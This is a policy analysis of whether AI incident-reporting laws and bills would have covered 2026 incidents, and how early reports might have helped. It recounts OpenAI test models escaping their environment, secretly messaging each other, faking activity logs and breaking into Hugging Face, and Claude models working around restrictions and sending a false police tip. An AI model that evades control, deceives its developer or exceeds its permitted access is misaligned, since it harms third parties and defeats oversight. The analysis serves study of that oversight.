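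Employees may also have a lot of money at stake. In May 2024 Vox revealed that, under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing staff could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI apologised and dropped the terms. The US financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects in large cases. Under SB 53's limit of $1 million per violation, a similar reward would be at most $300,000, which might not persuade someone with millions of dollars in shares to report. Larger penalties would increase the reward.

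### Evaluators inside the companies

Two developers have let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like an employee's. Anthropic compared the evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. It can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't block publication. In November OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works on an agreed range of questions, and OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

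Evaluators inside a company can watch a model develop, notice which tests were skipped and talk to the people who ran the others. A yearly auditor would miss much of that. Inside evaluators can also publish warnings without waiting for the company to decide that something counts as an incident.

Unlike bank examiners, outside evaluators work under agreements with the companies and have no legal powers. A company could decline to renew an agreement after an embarrassing report, and its rivals don't have to let evaluators in at all. A law could require the largest developers to give evaluators access, protect evaluators from dismissal over their findings and require them to report listed capabilities directly to the authority.

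Access alone may not be enough. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 open findings against it. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

### Combining the checks

Checks can be effective together even if each one misses some concealment. Suppose that an audit has a 30 percent chance of finding a hidden result, an employee has a 20 percent chance of reporting it and an outside researcher has a 15 percent chance of discovering it. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 52 percent (1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.85). In the example of the $36 million report, that is well above the 29 percent needed under the FRONTIER Act's penalties and the 17 percent needed under those of the AI Incident Reporting Act. But it is far below the 97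 percent needed under SB 53's penalties, so California would have to raise them even if it adopted all three checks.

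## Testing the rules on incidents of 2026

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, no American AI law clearly required OpenAI to report it. California's emergency office later concluded that SB 53 did not require a report. The FRONTIER Act probably would have required one if it had been in force. But if its 72-hour deadline started on the day OpenAI connected its own test with the break-in, the report would have been due two days after OpenAI told the public. The law could have required an earlier report only if the duty had begun with the warning signs that OpenAI's staff saw in May, June and early July.

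### What the models reached, and who knew

The test, called ExploitGym, involved two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that the company never intended to release. The research model did most of the damage. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one. They gained administrator-level access to one of the clusters of machines that run Hugging Face's services. They also took credentials for its cloud accounts, databases and internal messaging system, read some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

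| Date (2026) | Event | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Models in training start leaving each other messages on an internal OpenAI service | Nobody, as far as the record shows |
| 26 May | Models reach the internet despite restrictions and use other people's exposed credentials on Hugging Face's site | An OpenAI team saw some of the messages and internet access at about this time |
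| 27 June | A security alert leads to the hacking test; on-call staff advise that it can continue | OpenAI's on-call staff |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that someone or something has taken administrator control of the service; they trace the problem and take it offline | OpenAI's security staff |
| 7–8 July | Hacking tests resume, and models reach the internet again | Nobody |
| 11–13 July | Models break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, probably from 13 July |
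| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it | The public |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its data | Neither company sees the connection |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to its own models, and it begins stopping the tests | OpenAI's security staff |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two events and tells Hugging Face | Both companies |
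| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement | The public |

The companies' statements confirm the last few dates. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on Thursday 16 July and dates the detection to "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July at the earliest. OpenAI (2026) published its first account on 21 July. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O’Brien) dates OpenAI's discovery to 18 or 19 July, but the technical report puts the alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July.

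The account of the events in May comes mainly from OpenAI. Two research nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour independently, but their investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July. According to Mission Local, they also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had responded.

### California's decision

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

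Others had been less certain. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, agreed that three of SB 53's four kinds of incident didn't apply, because they require injury, death or catastrophic damage. The fourth, deception of the developer, has three conditions:

1. **The model used deceptive techniques against its developer.** In July Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. METR reported on 26 August, after the hearing, that they had faked parts of their own activity logs. If they did so to mislead OpenAI, they probably met this condition.
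2. **This happened outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour.** KQED took the law to exclude the whole evaluation. But OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception or an attack on a real company, so the exemption probably doesn't apply.
3. **The episode demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena thought this the hardest condition to satisfy, since the hack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

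The third condition is still open to argument. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the July incident involved both. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" for the world. But the definition also requires a risk of harm on a huge scale, and stealing the answers to a test falls far short of that. Cal OES's reading is defensible, though the evidence of faked logs makes it weaker than it was on 10 August.

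If the law had applied, OpenAI would have had 15 days from discovery, so a report counted from 20 July would have been due on 4 August. The following invented report might have been enough:

> Between 11 and 13 July 2026, two of our models entered another company's systems without permission during an internal test. They disguised some of their activity from us, in a way that may materially increase catastrophic risk. The incident involved internal use of a frontier model.

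It covers everything SB 53 requires without mentioning Hugging Face or any of the warnings since May. The public would not have seen it, and companies may remove trade secrets even from what legislators and the governor see (CalMatters, 2025).

Cal OES may have learned something about the incident because SB 53 separately requires developers to send it summaries of the risks from internal use. OpenAI said in July that it would review the incident under its own safety framework after completing its investigation. If that review assessed catastrophic risk, and if testing a model counts as using it internally, OpenAI would have to send the state a summary, which could arrive up to three months later on the default schedule. The framework's commitments are also legally binding, as METR's *Frontier AI regulations* explains, so a large developer could be fined for breaking them even if the incident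 itself is not reportable.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. The original version of New York's RAISE Act would also have come closer to covering it, since it included a model acting without a user's request, although it too required evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. On 22 August OpenAI called for California to strengthen SB 53 (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September Governor Newsom issued an order to reconsider the definition of an incident. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed.

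### The other laws and bills

New York's and Illinois's laws had not taken effect in July, and sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. The table treats each text as if it had been in force and counts from 20 July, when OpenAI found evidence that its models were involved.

| | Was a report due? | Deadline | Recipient | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
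| SB 53 (California) | No, according to Cal OES; arguable | 4 August | Cal OES | Date, reasons, short description, internal use |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Probably not; same definition | 23 July | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Same as California |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Probably not; same definition | 23 July | State emergency agency and attorney general | Much the same |
| EU AI Act and code | Uncertain, and perhaps only for GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 July, if it was a serious cybersecurity breach | The EU's AI Office | Dates, harm, chain of events, model involved, response |
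| FRONTIER Act | Probably yes, as loss of control | 23 July | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Date, reasons, internal use; the department may ask for more |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Probably yes, if Commerce had designated the developer | 27 July | Commerce Department | Discovery date, description, method and failed safeguards, as far as known; later supplements |

Under the **FRONTIER Act**, the answer depends on what counts as loss of control. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, takes the phrase to cover any model that breaks out of its test environment, but asks Congress to define it beyond dispute. OpenAI could argue that it never lost control because it could stop the tests at any time, and began doing so within six hours of the alert on 19 July. That argument is weak because the models had been attacking another company for several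 days without OpenAI's knowledge, so it couldn't have stopped them during that time.

The **AI Incident Reporting Act** (H.R. 9477) covers attempts to evade oversight or gain access that a model should not have. OpenAI would be excused only if it met every condition of the bill's exemption for tests. It would have trouble with at least two:

- The test must have been designed to elicit the behaviour. OpenAI wanted the models to hack targets inside the test, so an attack on Hugging Face falls outside that design.
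- The behaviour must not indicate how the model would act in real use. OpenAI emphasises that the models ran without the safeguards it uses in its products. But its July statement also acknowledged that the incident showed these capabilities "do apply in real-world settings."

The requirement that the model not be "in production deployment" is harder to apply. Customers could use GPT-5.6 Sol, but the copies in the test were configured differently, and the research model had no customers. Even if OpenAI had qualified for the exemption, it might still have had to report the models' hacking capability, because the bill doesn't exempt capabilities discovered in tests. The main uncertainty is whether the Commerce Department would have designated a developer based on a model it might not have known about.

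In **Europe**, the difficulty is that the research model was never on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the EU's reporting rules may not cover this model, which carried out most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Copies of it ran code on one Hugging Face server and moved some private data into a public dataset. OpenAI might therefore have had to report only GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the incident. It is also unclear whether the code's "serious cybersecurity breach" includes an attack by a model as well as on its developer. If it doesn't, the incident probably caused too little harm to count, though OpenAI might still have had to revise its risk report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

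The American government's voluntary framework has a similar gap. It gives officials access to models before release, but this one was not going to be released. A reporting duty that began at release would not have covered this case, the most serious so far. Covino and colleagues recommend extending the framework to models that a developer uses only internally.

Any of these reports would have needed correcting. Both companies revised their public accounts over the following weeks. On 28 July, for example, OpenAI added that its models had used accounts on four other services during the incident. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such changes are not a sign of failure as long as each correction is dated, because readers can then see what a company knew and when.

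### What Hugging Face had to report

Hugging Face was the victim, but it had clearer legal duties than OpenAI because breach notification laws apply to whoever holds the data. Which duties it had to perform depends on whether the models reached personal data. On 16 July the company was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers or partners, and it promised to contact any it had.

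The GDPR covers the personal data of Hugging Face's users in Europe. If the company became aware of a personal data breach on 13 July, it had until 16 July to notify a data protection authority, unless the breach was unlikely to put people at risk. Its public statement mentions a report to law enforcement but not to a data protection authority. *It’s official, HuggingFace was hacked* (Gülen, 2024) says the company reported an earlier hack in 2024 to both. Hugging Face may still have complied with the law this time, since it may have notified an authority without announcing it, or may have found no personal data in what the models took.

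In California, Hugging Face would have had 30 days, until about 12 August, to notify residents whose unencrypted personal information the models had acquired. State law counts an email address together with a password as personal information. Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens, which work much like passwords, but it is uncertain whether a stolen token alone would require a notice. If a customer's private dataset contained personal information, Hugging Face would have had to tell that customer immediately.

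OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data, so it had no similar notices to send. Although no AI law required it to, OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and contacted the owners of other services that its models had used.

### The disclosures that followed

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic and Meta to disclose that their AI systems had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' working systems. Around the start of September, Reuters connected OpenAI's agents to the undisclosed takeover of a German website in May. According to Mission Local, SB 53 covered none of these cases.

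The number of similar cases that remain unknown is hard to estimate. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed models escaping from test environments, but that other developers might also have incidents to disclose. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

Anthropic disclosed more cases on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the effects as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

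In one of these cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic learned of the tip about two months later, and the police called the delay "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

| | Claude works around a restriction on a real website | The false tip to police |
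|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | No, unless it deceived Anthropic and showed a higher catastrophic risk | No: nobody was hurt, and the model misled the police, not Anthropic |
| EU AI Act and code | Probably not: too little harm | Probably not: too little harm |
| FRONTIER Act | Possibly, as loss of control; within 72 hours | Doubtful; within 72 hours if it counts |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Probably, if Claude sought access it should not have had; within 7 days | Possibly, as a near miss; within 7 days |

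If reports were due, they would go to the same offices as in the Hugging Face case and contain the same information. The deadlines would run from when Anthropic discovered each case, not from when the action occurred.

The tip is hard to classify because anyone may use a police tip line, so the model didn't need to break into anything. Under the FRONTIER Act, the classification would depend on whether sending the tip went beyond the limits Anthropic had set. Haiku 4.5 is also one of Anthropic's smaller models and may fall below the computing threshold for a frontier model. If so, neither the state laws nor the FRONTIER Act would cover it, regardless of what it did.

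The AI Incident Reporting Act's rule on near misses fits better, because Anthropic's safeguards didn't stop the tip, which failed because someone or something on the receiving end treated it as spam. A false lead in a murder case could send detectives after an innocent person. But the Commerce Department would have to decide whether that harm was serious enough, and whether this tip could have caused it.

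A rule requiring developers to notify any organisation whose systems a model has entered without permission would have helped Hugging Face but not the Philadelphia police. The rule should also cover organisations to which a model has sent false information or an unauthorised request that they might act on.

### What an earlier report could have changed

OpenAI's report could hardly have prevented the break-in if the time limit for reporting ran from 20 July, a week after the break-in ended. The table shows how much starting from an earlier date would have helped under three time limits, ignoring for now whether each law would have counted the warning sign as an incident.

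| What OpenAI's staff had seen | 72 hours (FRONTIER Act) | 7 days (AI Incident Reporting Act) | 15 days (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May: forbidden internet access | 29 May | 2 June | 10 June |
| 27 June: suspicious activity traced to the hacking test | 30 June | 4 July | 12 July |
| 5 July: administrator control of an internal service | 8 July | 12 July | 20 July |
| 20 July: link to Hugging Face | 23 July | 27 July | 4 August |

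Six of the twelve dates fall before the intrusion began on 11 July. The forbidden internet access in May was arguably a loss of control under the FRONTIER Act. OpenAI might have replied that a model fetching a missing file was an ordinary fault in a test environment, and that would have sounded reasonable at the time. By 5 July its staff had found unauthorised administrator control, so the case for a report was much stronger.

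A report on 8 July would have given the government three days, but officials probably couldn't have used them. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the signs by then didn't suggest one. The Under Secretary could have telephoned OpenAI and asked why it had restarted the tests on 7 July, but could not have demanded records. If developers had to report every escape, this report might also have been in a long queue.

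The duty might have had more effect inside OpenAI. One team had seen the messages and the internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't understand that models were communicating with each other. They dealt with a damaged service and let the tests resume two days later. Whoever wrote a report would have had to ask what else staff had noticed. OpenAI's technical report acknowledges that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed or failed to act on them. Still, a company can file a form without connecting the facts, especially if only a short description is required.

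A warning to Hugging Face might have been more useful than one to the government. OpenAI's models had already used exposed credentials belonging to Hugging Face's users in May. OpenAI has no evidence that this misuse was part of the July attack, but on 10 July the models found 14 more working credentials in a public dataset on Hugging Face's site. If Hugging Face had heard about the first misuse in late May, it would have had six weeks to search its site for exposed credentials and cancel them. That wouldn't have fixed the flaws in its servers, and the models might have found another way in.

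Such warnings may have limited effect. On 6 July OpenAI told JFrog, which made the internal software that OpenAI's models had taken over, about the flaw the models had used. OpenAI had already blocked it, but two days later the models reached the internet again by other means.

Earlier reports could also have shortened the confusion after the attack. *Congress moves at tech pace* observes that the public heard from the victim first and from the attacker's developer five days later. When the two companies compared notes on 20 July, Hugging Face reported that the address of an OpenAI server had appeared in its investigation. An office that held both Hugging Face's evidence and a report of OpenAI's trouble on 5 July might have matched them by 16 July. The intrusion was over by then, but on 19 July models in OpenAI's tests took control of one of the company's own research clusters, which an earlier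 match might have prevented.

None of this would have helped the Philadelphia police, because nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip. A reporting deadline can't shorten the time it takes to notice a problem. To shorten it, a law would have to require monitoring, for example by making developers review within a few days everything a model has sent to outside systems during a test. Developers that didn't want to do these reviews could cut the test off from the internet, as Anthropic eventually did.
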